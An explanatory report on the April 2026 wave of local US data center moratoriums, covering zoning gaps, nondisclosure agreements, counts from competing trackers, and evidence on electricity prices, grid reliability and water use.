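# The April 2026 wave of local data center moratoriums in the United States

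## What is a data center moratorium, and why were towns adopting them by 2026?

A data center moratorium, also called a pause, is a temporary halt on new data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers that store data and run online services. A county or city that adopts one stops taking or approving applications for data centers while its staff study them and write rules. A utility can do something similar by temporarily declining to connect new data centers. Local governments in the United States rarely aimed moratoriums at data centers before 2025. That changed as technology companies sought land and electricity for artificial intelligence (AI), often in places that had never dealt with a data center.

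### Data centers and "hyperscale"

Large computing facilities date back to the 1940s (Rockefeller Institute of Government, 2026). Websites, video streaming, and bank and hospital software run on them. Some companies keep their own data centers, while others rent space in a "colocation" center that another firm owns. According to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a guide for Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), computing equipment uses about half of a data center's electricity, and cooling uses roughly another 40 percent.

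The industry usually measures a data center's size by the power it can draw at once, in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The first phase of a campus in Boyce, Louisiana, will draw 300 MW. That would supply roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

"Hyperscale" has no agreed minimum size. Lawson and colleagues put the minimum at 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, though some hyperscale buildings exceed a million square feet. Starke County, Indiana's *Notice of Public Hearing Data Center Moratorium* (2025) applies the term to any data center above 5,000 square feet. The lawyer Michael Bommarito, who surveyed these moratoriums nationwide, uses it in *Moratorium Nation* (2026) for campuses of 100 MW or more on several hundred acres. His usage comes closest to describing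 the facilities in most of the 2026 disputes, which were very large and built by or for a big technology company.

By April 2026, the United States had more than 3,000 working data centers and more than 1,500 in development, according to a Pew Research Center estimate cited by Wiseman (2026) of Penn State. Other counts differ widely, partly because some include sites as small as a few servers in a closet. Data centers used about 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024, and a Department of Energy study projects that their share will reach 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030.

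### How a project gets its land, zoning, power and water

A data center site has to be big enough and close to both a transmission line with spare capacity and fast fiber-optic cable, according to the University of Michigan's *What Michigan Local Governments Should Know About Data Centers* (2026). If the cooling system will use water, the site also needs a good source of it. Tax exemptions often decide which locality a developer chooses.

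The county, city or township decides whether land can be used for a data center. Its zoning code divides the territory into districts and lists what an owner may build in each. If a data center is a *by-right use* in a district, the developer needs no special vote as long as the plans meet the code. Officials decide on a *conditional use* case by case and can attach conditions. Some codes call this a special exception or a special use permit. The National League of Cities' *Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025) describes both approaches in Virginia. Fairfax County allows data centers by right in certain industrial and commercial zones, with buffers and size thresholds, while Harrisonburg ended by-right approval and now requires a special use permit.

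Data center companies negotiate for electricity separately, usually with the local utility. In the early 1900s, the states gave each utility a monopoly over its territory. In return, the utility must serve everyone there, and a state regulator must approve its rates. A large new customer therefore matters to every *ratepayer*, anyone who pays the utility's regulated charges. Some regulators have approved a *large-load tariff*, special terms meant to make very large customers cover the costs they cause. Michigan's utility commission approved one for customers above 100 MW, with 15-year contracts and minimum bills.

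A developer can also contract with a particular power plant that feeds the grid, or build its own plant beside the data center, which the industry calls "behind-the-meter" power. Lawson and colleagues cite an analysis in which only a quarter of planned data center capacity would be powered behind the meter, and very little of it was running by mid-2026. One attraction is speed, since new power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build than a data center.

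A data center gets its water from a public utility or from the developer's own wells and intakes, which may need a state permit. In Michigan, anyone installing pumps that can draw 70 gallons a minute needs approval first. The hyperscale centers that use the most water can require up to five million gallons a day. Closed-loop cooling needs little or no water but uses more electricity. Most sites also keep diesel generators for outages.

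Different bodies make decisions about a data center's power, water, and location, and none of them judges the project as a whole. Michigan's utility commission can attach conditions to a power contract, but it doesn't control where data centers go or issue water permits. The zoning board controls the location but not electricity rates. For a resident who objects to the whole project, the town or county meeting is the obvious place to go.

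### What counts as a moratorium

Bommarito defines a moratorium as a temporary halt that goes together with active planning work and addresses a problem officials have identified. If a measure lacks any one of these features, he considers it a permanent ban, an arbitrary freeze or an indefinite delay rather than a moratorium.

A *ban* has no end date, though many headlines and news reports use the word for a one-year pause. A zoning change can restrict data centers without stopping them. Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, ended by-right approval and now reviews each project individually. That rule is permanent, but projects can still be approved. Staff can also delay projects unofficially by letting applications sit. For the developer, this may have the same effect as a moratorium, but nobody has voted on it, held a hearing or set an end date.

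In practice, moratoriums don't always follow the definition closely. Only 64 percent of the ordinances Bommarito analyzed include an explicit statement that the government intends to study the matter. Their median length is 365 days. Some of these ordinances are aimed at solar farms or battery storage.

A workable pause also has to specify the types of development it covers, the area, the applications or permits on hold, and the period, according to a slide deck for local officials by Jamie Palmer, a planner at Indiana University (Palmer (2025), in *Development Moratoria*). Palmer adds that a pause cannot be retroactive. Developers may already have *vested rights*, which legally protect a project from later rules once it reaches a stage set by state law. In Indiana, that stage is filing a complete application, after which the developer can rely on the rules in force on the filing date for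 at least three years.

If a county waits for an application before writing its rules, the new rules may not apply to the project that prompted them. Officials in Huntington County, Indiana, moved for a pause in February 2026 with no active application because they feared one might arrive before they had standards, according to the inventory *Indiana Moratoria* (2026).

State law determines whether a local government can impose a moratorium. Under *home rule*, a local government can act unless the state forbids it, while under *Dillon's Rule* it has only the powers the state has granted. A state legislature can also override local rules, which is called *preemption*.

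A moratorium can lead to new zoning rules or a permanent ban. White County, Indiana, adopted a six-month moratorium in October 2025, then replaced it with zoning rules for data centers that cover water, noise, setbacks and emergency response. Groton, Connecticut, replaced a one-year moratorium with a permanent ban on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, recommends Groton's example to others in *Bans and Moratoriums*.

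### The gap in the zoning codes

Most zoning codes were written before hyperscale data centers existed, so officials had to fit them into the closest category. St. Charles, Missouri, treated them as warehouses, according to the council papers for the City of St. Charles' *Special Session of the City Council* (2025). Starke County had no category for them, which its lawyers called "a defect in the Zoning Ordinance" in the draft of the county's *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2025).

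The warehouse label fits a data center's appearance, since it is a big, plain building with few people going in or out, but not its electricity use. A single hyperscale building may cover 250,000 square feet and use up to 50 times as much power per square foot as a typical commercial building, by Bommarito's figures. Its cooling equipment runs day and night. It may need only 50 to 150 permanent workers, so it doesn't resemble a factory or an office either. Rules written for warehouses are unlikely to cover electrical load, cooling water or fan noise at night.

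Bommarito found that governments cite this gap more often than any other reason for a pause, though only about 40 percent of the ordinances document it. The American Planning Association's *Spotlight on Zoning Practice* recommends defining data centers as a separate use and regulating them by size, power or water demand. Drafting and hearings take months, and a pause gives governments that time. Janet McCabe of Indiana University said that communities were using the time to decide how to regulate data centers, or whether they wanted them at all, as reported in WBOI's *Nearly a third of Indiana counties have moved to restrict data centers* (2026).

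### AI investment and secret negotiations

Gaps in zoning codes became a problem for towns when developers began looking for data center sites well beyond the established markets. Industry estimates put announced spending on data centers at more than $1 trillion for 2024 through 2029.

Much of that search took place under nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which local officials promise to keep a company's plans, and often its name, confidential. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center. They found at least one NDA in 25 of 31 localities, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Economic development offices had used NDAs for years, but the projects they covered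 had grown larger.

Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026) reports that a resident of northwest Louisiana asked her mayor and several state legislators about a development near her and got no answer because they had all signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). She learned that Amazon was building a $12 billion data center complex only when the governor announced it in February 2026. In Boyce, the project went by the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel", and every member of the board that negotiated the deal had signed an NDA. Water use can also be kept secret. A Virginia water authority agreed to supply a data center, then redacted the volume from the contract, and a local news outlet took it to court, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026).

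Wes Cummins, who runs the developer of the Boyce project, defended NDAs to reporters. He said his firm is publicly traded, so news of a new campus is inside information, and an NDA keeps officials from unknowingly breaking trading rules. He also conceded that the practice "just feels sneaky to people". Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, said that without NDAs her agency's work "just doesn't happen". David Cuillier, who studies public records at the University of Florida, sees NDAs as a bargaining tool, because a developer moving from county to county does better when it knows more than the officials it negotiates with.

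Bourgeois's claim is too strong. In West Feliciana Parish, in her own state, officials signed no NDA and posted the land, water and power agreements online. The parish still got a $10 billion data center, though residents there have complaints too. Legislators in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio have introduced bills against NDAs for data centers, and in August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, barred the agencies he oversees from using them.

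Secrecy also affected the timing of the pauses. Residents who learn of a project only when it appears on a public agenda have a few weeks to respond, and a moratorium is one of the few measures a council can adopt that quickly.

### The pauses before April 2026

In early 2025, commissioners in Marshall County, in northern Indiana, took up two-year pauses on data centers, large solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture. The data center ordinance, dated February 3, was the first data center pause in the state. No particular project had prompted it, and only one or two people spoke at the planning hearing, according to GIANT fm's *Commissioners approve 2-year moratorium ordinances on 1st reading*.

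A year later, *Marshall County Commissioners move to ban industrial solar farms and data centers*, from the same local station, GIANT fm, described the pause as a one-year measure with about four months left. A state law may explain the discrepancy. Starting in July 2025, it limited local pauses on electricity generation, including solar farms, to one year, and a year from that date matches the four months remaining. This is a guess, though, because the law does not mention data centers.

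The Marshall County commissioners doubted they could finish proper rules in time. One of them, Stan Klotz, proposed a ban instead, saying he was tired of paying lawyers and the county could lift the ban later. GIANT fm's *Marshall County Commissioners enact permanent ban on data centers* reported that they adopted it on April 20, 2026, and that county leaders thought it might be Indiana's first.

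In St. Charles, a city near St. Louis, the developer CRG Cumulus proposed a roughly $1 billion AI data center on 440 acres off Highway 370, near the city's well field. Residents objected to the secrecy around "Project Cumulus" and to the risk of contaminated water. The company withdrew its application in August 2025, before the council voted, according to KBIA's *Public opposition sinks St. Charles data center plans* (2025).

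The council still unanimously adopted a one-year pause on August 22, with all ten members as sponsors (Grumke, 2025, *Outrage over secretive Missouri data center pushes city to ban new applications*). The pause applied to everything from grading permits to occupancy permits for any facility used primarily for data processing or storage, including email servers and bitcoin mining. It gave city staff a year to study changes to the zoning code.

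Peculiar, Missouri, adopted a 100-day pause a year before St. Charles did, according to the inventory *Missouri Moratoria* (2026), although St. Louis Magazine's *St. Charles data center fight draws St. Louis’ attention* called St. Charles the first US city to adopt a data center moratorium. St. Charles drew the national attention and went further than most cities. Its staff drafted a code change that removed data centers from the warehouse category and left them off every list of permitted or conditional uses, which amounts to a ban. The council approved the change 7–1 on May 19, 2026, according to *Floodplain Win* by GRHA, a conservation group that had opposed the data center project.

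By early March 2026, legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills for statewide pauses, but none had become law, according to States Newsroom's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026). Fulton County, which borders Marshall County, adopted a one-year pause that same week. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a pause after a state senator sent a letter saying they lacked the authority and threatening legal action.

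## What happened in April 2026, and how many places had acted?

Roughly 30 local bodies in the United States adopted a data center pause in April 2026, and about a dozen more were considering one. Ohio had the most adoptions, with ten, followed by North Carolina with six.

The table lists the main actions in date order. Most of the dates come from the state pages of Bommarito's inventory, chiefly *Ohio Moratoria* (2026), *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), *Michigan Moratoria* (2026) and *Illinois Moratoria* (2026). Bommarito gives only the month for Oklahoma City, Carver and Seattle. The Denver entry draws on *Colorado Moratoria* (2026).

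| Date | Place and body | Outcome in April | Length | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 6 | Massillon, Ohio, city council | Passed | 180 days | Data centers |
| April 7 | Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, Michigan, board of directors | Passed unanimously | No end date | AI data centers on tribal lands |
| April 9 | Canton Township, Ohio, trustees | Passed | 12 months | Data centers |
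| April 13 | Shawnee Township, Ohio, trustees | Passed | 18 months | Data centers, battery storage, solar |
| April 13 | Tallmadge, Ohio, city council | Passed | 6 months, or until the code changes | Data centers |
| April 13 | Wendell, North Carolina, town board | Passed | To December 31, 2026 | Data centers, cryptocurrency mining |
| April 14 | Apex, North Carolina, town council | Passed unanimously | 12 months | Data centers, cryptocurrency mining |
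| April 14 | Avon, Ohio, city council | Passed | To April 14, 2027 | Data centers |
| April 15 | Kent, Ohio, city council | Passed | Up to 1 year | Data centers |
| April 15 | Providence Township, Ohio, trustees | Passed | 12 months | Data centers |
| April 16 | Clyde, North Carolina, town government | Passed | 12 months | New and expanded data centers |
| April 20 | Ravenna, Ohio, city council | Passed | 12 months | Data centers, cryptocurrency mining |
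| April 20 | Rowan County, North Carolina, commissioners | Passed unanimously | 1 year | New data centers, except a project on Long Ferry Road |
| April 20 | Tiffin, Ohio, city council | Passed 6–0 | Up to 12 months | New data centers and conversions |
| April 21 | Findlay, Ohio, city council | Passed 9–1 | 12 months | Data centers |
| April 21 | Orange County, North Carolina, commissioners | Passed 6–0 | 1 year | Large data centers, cryptocurrency mining |
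| April 21 | Swain County, North Carolina, commissioners | Passed unanimously | 12 months | Data centers and other "high-impact" facilities |
| April 21 | Watauga County, North Carolina, commissioners | Hearing held, no vote on record | 1 year proposed | Data centers |
| April 22 | Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority, Michigan, board | Passed | 12 months | Water service to data centers |
| April 23 | Champaign County, Illinois, county board | Passed | 12 months | Large data centers |
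| April 27 | Morgan County, Illinois, county board | Passed | 6 months | Data centers |
| April 28 | Cleveland, Ohio, council member | Proposed | 1 year | Data centers |
| April | Oklahoma City, Oklahoma, city government | Passed | To December 2026 | Data centers |
| April | Carver, Minnesota, city government | Passed | 1 year | Data centers |
| April | Seattle, Washington, city government | Proposed | Not recorded | Data centers |
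| April | Denver, Colorado, city council | Hearing set for May 18 | 1 year proposed | Data centers |

Seattle and Denver both adopted their pauses later. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* records Seattle's, and Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026) records Denver's. Adhikari wrote the tracker for GatherGov, a company that sells monitoring of local government meetings. Carver's adoption is inferred from Bommarito's inventory, which lists two Minnesota pauses in force and two pending. The pending ones appear to be Minneapolis's and Waite Park's, which would make Carver's one of the two in force. The inventory has no entry for Anchorage or anywhere else in Alaska.

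The Sault Tribe's board called its resolution a moratorium, but it is closer to a ban because it has no end date. It lasts until a future board lifts it, after studies of the effects on the environment, cultural resources and the power supply.

Several places on the list share a name with another place that acted. A different Morgan County, in Georgia, approved a 120-day pause in 2026. The town of Canton, North Carolina, adopted one in February, two months before Canton Township, Ohio. Baltimore County, Maryland, paused data center permits in February, while in the separate city of Baltimore the council president had only proposed a pause on data centers of 10 MW or more, according to S&P Global (2026).

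### What the April pauses had in common

Findlay's single dissenting vote is the only one on record among the April adoptions. Public Radio East's *Orange County passes one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that the board there was unanimous. In Illinois, officials disagreed over how long the pauses should last. A Champaign County committee had cut the proposed pause from 12 months to nine, but the full board restored the 12 months after dozens of residents asked for it, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County Board approves 1-year data center moratorium* (2026). Morgan County's state's attorney cut a proposed 12-month pause to six months to make it easier to defend legally, Scott (2026) reported in *Data Centers Proposals to get 6 month Review*.

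Many of these places had no pending data center proposal to stop. Officials in Wendell, Clyde, Tallmadge and Tiffin reported no applications, and in Apex the developer had already withdrawn. Rowan County had a project under way, but state law exempted it from the moratorium, according to WFAE's *Rowan County approves one-year moratorium on new data centers* (2026). So the number of moratoriums is a poor measure of how many projects they delayed.

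Copying helps explain why pauses appeared in clusters. Providence Township's trustees reused the wording of the pause that nearby Waterville Township had adopted in December 2025. GatherGov recorded moratorium activity in 1,030 jurisdictions in 2026 and found that 88 of them had referred in meetings to another place's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger. A town that borrows an ordinance saves most of the drafting work, and its residents can point to a neighbor that has already acted.

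Maine's legislature also passed a statewide pause on April 14, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026).

### How many places acted that month

Bommarito's inventory has 46 entries dated April 2026. Twelve were proposals or had no recorded outcome, including those for Cleveland, Seattle, Denver and Watauga County. Another five don't belong in the month's total. Three Michigan townships had acted by February, a pause in McDowell County, North Carolina, had ended in January 2024, and other rules had already replaced a cryptocurrency pause in Waterville, Washington.

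That leaves 29 adoptions. Twenty of them have an exact date and appear in the table. The other nine have only a month:

- Oklahoma City and Pawhuska, Oklahoma
- Carver, Minnesota
- Oakley, California
- Decatur County, Georgia
- DeKalb County, Indiana
- Riley County, Kansas
- Bangor, Maine
- Manitowoc County, Wisconsin

At least 20 local bodies in four states adopted pauses in April, and the total was probably about 30 in 12 states. It may well be higher, because small townships often publish nothing online.

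April was also early in the wave. GatherGov's count of "data center moratorium" mentions in city and county meetings passed 100 a month in early 2026 and 800 a month by summer, and was still rising in August.

### What Bommarito's 222 includes

Bommarito counted 222 moratoriums in 30 states through the end of April 2026. About 207 of them mention data centers, but the count also includes moratoriums that cover solar, wind, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining. Of the 213 with a recorded date, 59 date from 2025 and 130 from January through April 2026.

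Bommarito's paper lists at least 222 communities where moratoriums were "enacted or proposed", although its abstract incorrectly says that all of them "have enacted such moratoria". The total of 130 for 2026 includes every entry dated that year, among them proposals in Cleveland and Seattle and two dated May in the Massachusetts towns of Gill and Heath. Archbold, Ohio, has an entry although its council tabled the idea in February.

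"Communities" is too generous as well, since some places have several entries. Bommarito puts the number of separate local jurisdictions at more than 180.

The *State-by-State Moratorium Index* (2026), which accompanies the paper, divides the 222 into 148 in force, 24 pending and 50 that had expired, been replaced or been rescinded. By that breakdown, governments had adopted 198 at some point. The index is more reliable than the paper's status column, which lists the Rowan and Orange county pauses as pending although both were in force.

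Excluding old and pending entries changes the state totals. Ohio still leads, with 31 of its 35 entries in force, and Michigan has 29 of 34. Georgia drops from 24 to 14 and North Carolina from 19 to 13. Washington State has 11 entries, but none are in force. Seattle's was still a proposal, and most of the rest were responses to cryptocurrency mining in 2018.

To build the inventory, Bommarito used AI agents to search government websites, meeting records and news archives in every state, according to *Methodology*. The agents collected about 4,400 documents. Language models then sorted the documents and extracted the details, which he checked by hand. This approach finds more than a newspaper search would, but it depends on what governments and local news outlets put online. In Michigan, the news site MLive had counted 51 jurisdictions when Bommarito had counted 34.

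*Known gaps and limitations* (2026) advises treating the inventory as a lower bound. That is right for the 198 adopted measures, but not for the full 222, which includes proposals that may have failed.

### Why the other trackers disagree

At least five other organizations published national figures in 2026:

- Interconnected Capital, a technology hedge fund, keeps a list of city, county and state measures. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* reported its figures in the spring.
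- The Information, a technology news outlet, published its count in June as *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*.
- The National League of Cities, which represents city governments, released a tracker in the summer, described in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).
- GatherGov searches meeting records from more than 9,000 cities and counties and uses a language model to sort each moratorium discussion by stage.
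- Scripps News, a broadcaster, published its figure in October in KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

| Count and source | Date in 2026 | Figure | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommarito | April | 222 | Adopted, proposed and past measures, some not about data centers |
| Interconnected Capital, in Tom's Hardware | Spring | 78 | 50 pauses in force, plus permanent bans, proposals and expired pauses |
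| The Information | June | More than 300 | Pauses and bans |
| National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | Summer | 76 | Attempts at a pause or ban, most of them successful |
| GatherGov, in Adhikari | September | 632 | Places that had taken a formal step, of which 295 had adopted or extended a pause |
| Scripps News, in KGTV | October | Nearly 500 | Places that had passed a pause or ban |

The biggest difference between trackers is whether they include proposals. GatherGov's headline count is 632 jurisdictions hitting "pause", but only 295 had adopted one, and that is the figure to compare with other trackers. In 232 of the 632, officials had only asked for a staff study or legal review. GatherGov's counts for each stage add up to 647, so it probably placed some jurisdictions in two stages.

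Some of the remaining differences between the counts come from the dates they cover. Bommarito found no local pauses in Florida or New Jersey in April, while GatherGov counted 37 jurisdictions in Florida and 33 in New Jersey in a formal process by September. The Information's total also goes back further than GatherGov's, which covers only activity since January 2026. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, gives the same "more than 300" and counts from 2023, with the vast majority from 2026.

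Most of the gap between GatherGov's count of 295 in early September and the nearly 500 Scripps reported a month later must come from what each organization searched and included. GatherGov recorded 270 adoptions in just over eight months, or about 33 a month, so another month of growth at that rate would explain only a small part of the gap. Scripps counted permanent bans as well as pauses. GatherGov monitors cities and counties, so it may miss townships, which account for 15 of Bommarito's 35 Ohio entries. Ohio ranks first in Bommarito's inventory but isn't among the top five states in GatherGov's.

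The two smallest totals come from selective lists. Interconnected Capital counted more than 60 pauses in force by early June, according to the Miami Herald, but Bommarito had already found 148 in April. The National League of Cities' count of 76 is also far too low as a national total. Route Fifty notes that the league's list is not exhaustive and that a Georgia Tech tracker lists almost 40 approved moratoriums in Georgia alone.

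Two trackers that list the same place can still count it differently if it has paused more than once. Oliver County, North Dakota, adopted a pause in December 2024 and lifted it in March 2025. It adopted a 90-day pause that May, which ran out in August, according to *North Dakota Moratoria* (2026). It adopted a third in March 2026. At the end of 2025, the county would have added zero to a count of pauses in force, one to a count of places that had ever paused, and two to a count of pauses adopted.

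The Scripps figure is the latest national count and the best available estimate of how many places had acted by October, though "paused" in its headline also covers permanent bans. State figures can mix categories too. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reported at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans in California since June, but that number includes measures still under debate.

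Local governments kept acting after October. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on November 9 to extend its pause to June 30, 2027. The extension would add an entry to a tracker that logs each vote but would not change the total in one that counts places.

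## What did residents object to, and does the evidence support them?

Residents in different states raised much the same complaints. They expected higher electricity bills, a strained grid, heavy water use, constant noise and diesel exhaust. They also objected to losing farmland and to giving tax breaks to projects that create few permanent jobs. Higher bills can affect everyone on a regional grid, not only the nearest houses, where the fans can be heard.

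### How much electricity 100 MW is

A data center that draws 100 MW in every hour of the year uses as much electricity as about 84,600 average US homes. It uses 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year (100 MW × 8,760 hours). The average US home used 863 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, or 10.356 MWh over the year, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's table *2024 Average Monthly Bill*.

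The same data center uses as much electricity as about 118,000 average homes in Michigan, where households use relatively little, but only about 61,000 in Louisiana. Both figures assume that the data center runs at full power all year. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a study from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), assumes that data centers use half of their capacity on average, which would halve the number of homes.

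### How a data center can raise or lower other people's bills

In regions with a wholesale electricity market, the grid operator uses the cheapest power plants first. The most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them. When a data center adds demand, the operator has to use more expensive plants, and suppliers pay the higher price for all their customers' electricity.

Some grid operators also hold capacity auctions, which pay power plant owners to commit to having their plants available when demand peaks in the future. If forecast demand grows faster than the supply of plants, the capacity price rises. Utilities pass that cost on to their customers too.

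A large customer may also need new transmission lines, substations or power plants. A utility recovers the cost of these through its rates over decades. If the data center closes early or uses much less power than planned, the remaining customers may have to pay for unneeded equipment, an expense known as stranded costs. Michigan Public (2025) described the worry that demand for AI could drop after Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, had made the massive new investments needed to serve data centers.

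A new customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else, because much of a utility's spending is fixed. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 million MWh, so each MWh must cover $100. A 100 MW data center adds 876,000 MWh of sales. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, the fixed cost falls to about $92 per MWh. If the utility must spend another $200 million a year on plants and lines, the fixed cost rises to about $110 per MWh. In this example, other customers save money only if the new spending stays below $87.6 million a year or the data center pays the difference.

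### Did bills go up?

Watten and his coauthors found that data centers lowered household electricity rates in the years before 2025. Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power. The researchers therefore looked for something that attracted data centers but had no other link to electricity prices. They chose the length of each state's highways in the 1947 interstate plan, because companies later laid fiber-optic cable along those routes, and they controlled for population and economic output.

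According to one estimate, a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity rates by about 0.4 percent. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew 160 percent between 2019 and 2024, which implies rates about 6 percent lower than they would have been without that growth.

One weakness of the method is that the highway plan predicts data center growth only modestly well, although a statistical test designed for that problem still rules out a price increase. Highways also attracted warehouses and factories, and the controls may not fully remove the effect of those businesses on electricity rates. Watten and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for larger AI campuses, or where shortages of turbines and transformers make new supply expensive.

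The study's data also end in 2024, just before capacity prices jumped in PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states, including Ohio. The price rose from $28.92 per MW per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). In the July 2026 auction it reached $325, the maximum the rules allowed. The total value of the capacity sold rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion.

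Utility Dive (2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $29.4 billion of the charges in the last four auctions, or 46 percent of the total, to data centers. Utility Dive also reported that data centers accounted for $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction, of which $6.2 billion came from unbuilt facilities that could come online by the delivery year beginning on June 1, 2027.

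According to PJM's market monitor, data centers added $10.48 per MWh to PJM's wholesale power price through the capacity market from January through July 2026, or 9 percent of that price. If a utility passed all of that on, an average Ohio home using 846 kWh a month would pay about $9 more on its monthly bill, which averaged $135 in 2024. Some customers pay less than this because their utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts. But the monitor's figure leaves out any effect data centers had on energy prices or transmission charges.

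The industry's reply is *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consulting firm E3. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid for the report and reviewed it before publication. E3 examined 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. In an earlier E3 study of Amazon sites in four utility territories, each site paid on average $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. E3 also points to other causes of rising rates, such as inflation, natural gas prices and wildfire prevention. Texas and Virginia had the largest growth in electricity demand and the smallest rate increases, while rates rose most in California and New York, where demand fell.

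E3's analysis of PJM is less reassuring. It attributes about half of the first big jump in capacity prices to demand growth, mainly from data centers, and the rest to causes such as plant retirements and changes in market rules. The report also mentions a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in some counties after their first data center arrived.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "subsidy". A data center can pay its utility the full cost of serving it and still raise the market price that everyone pays. Finding no subsidy therefore doesn't show that data centers had no effect on bills.

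*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulated Texas's main grid in 2030 with 371 announced data centers, totaling 38.9 GW. In the simulation, households paid 1.64 cents more per kWh during the May–October peak season, or about $18 a month for a home using the Texas average of 1,096 kWh. Higher wholesale prices caused 68 percent of the increase, and transmission charges caused the other 32 percent.

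The increase fell to 0.92 cents when developers could build gas plants next to the data centers. It ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the researchers used. Developers are unlikely to build every announced project, but a smaller build-out wouldn't reduce the increase proportionally. The wholesale part of the increase was 0.67 cents with a quarter of the announced load, compared with 1.12 cents with the full load.

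Residents who blamed data centers for the nationwide rise in electricity rates before 2025 were probably wrong. Residents of the PJM grid region have a good case that data centers have raised their rates since mid-2025. Elsewhere, the effect on rates depends on whether new supply keeps up with demand.

### Large-load tariffs as a remedy

Regulators have responded with large-load tariffs. Beer and colleagues counted 38 new ones between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. Michigan's regulators approved one for Consumers Energy in November 2025. The Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers* (2025) gives the main terms:

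- **Size:** The tariff covers customers of at least 100 MW, including owners whose sites of 20 MW or more add up to 100 MW. The largest customer on the utility's ordinary rate for big users draws 28 MW.
- **Contract:** The customer signs up for at least 15 years, with up to five years to reach full power. The contract renews for five years at a time, and the customer must give four years' notice to end it.
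- **Minimum bill:** The customer pays for at least 80 percent of its contracted demand, whether or not it uses the power.
- **Exit fee:** A customer that leaves early owes the minimum monthly bill for every month left on the contract.
- **Collateral:** The customer puts up security equal to half of the exit fee, and the amount shrinks as the contract runs down.

Under these terms, a 100 MW data center that closed five years into a 15-year contract would owe ten more years of minimum monthly bills, each based on 80 MW. Consumers Energy would have to try to reduce the amount owed by finding other customers for the power.

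These terms deal well with stranded costs, but they don't settle how the utility divides its ordinary costs among customers, which the commission left to later rate cases. Consumers Energy must also show, for each new large customer, that nobody else is subsidizing it. A tariff covers only what a data center pays its own utility, so it cannot stop extra demand from raising prices across a regional market. Most of the tariffs are too new for anyone to know how they will work when a large customer leaves.

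### Strain on the grid

PJM tries to buy enough capacity that demand should exceed supply on no more than one day in ten years. That requires about 20 percent more than its forecast peak demand. The July 2026 auction left PJM with only 14.7 percent more, which is 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. The previous auction fell short by a similar amount, which PJM blamed on an "unprecedented surge in data center load" combined with supply chain problems.

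PJM says it may still be able to serve everyone despite the shortfall, but with thinner reserves and more risk. The July auction brought in only 525 MW from new and upgraded power plants, even though high prices should attract new ones. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will rise from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030, largely because of data centers.

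Grid reliability also depends on where a data center connects. Zhou and colleagues simulated adding 5 GW of demand at six places in Texas without building anything new. Near Houston, Austin and southern Dallas–Fort Worth, and at Tolar, the grid fell short by 25 to 140 gigawatt-hours over the season. At Childress, where transmission lines are weaker, the shortfall was 18,700 gigawatt-hours. New lines solved the problem at every location, and so did gas plants beside the data centers in the one weather year the researchers tested.

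The industry responds that data centers can bring their own generation or use less power when the grid is short. Some contracts already require them to use less. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2025) approved a deal that requires the utility DTE Electric to reduce or cut off a data center's power in a grid emergency before it interrupts other customers. The commission also noted that Michigan had not had a forced outage from a lack of generation since its regional energy market began.

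### Water

How much water a data center uses depends mostly on how it gets rid of heat. Evaporative cooling works like sweat, with water carrying heat away as it turns to vapor. A closed loop recirculates the same water past the servers, but the heat still has to leave the building. If fans and outside air remove it, which engineers call dry cooling, the site uses very little water. If the loop passes its heat to an evaporative tower, the site can still use a lot, so a developer's promise of "closed-loop cooling" doesn't guarantee low water use.

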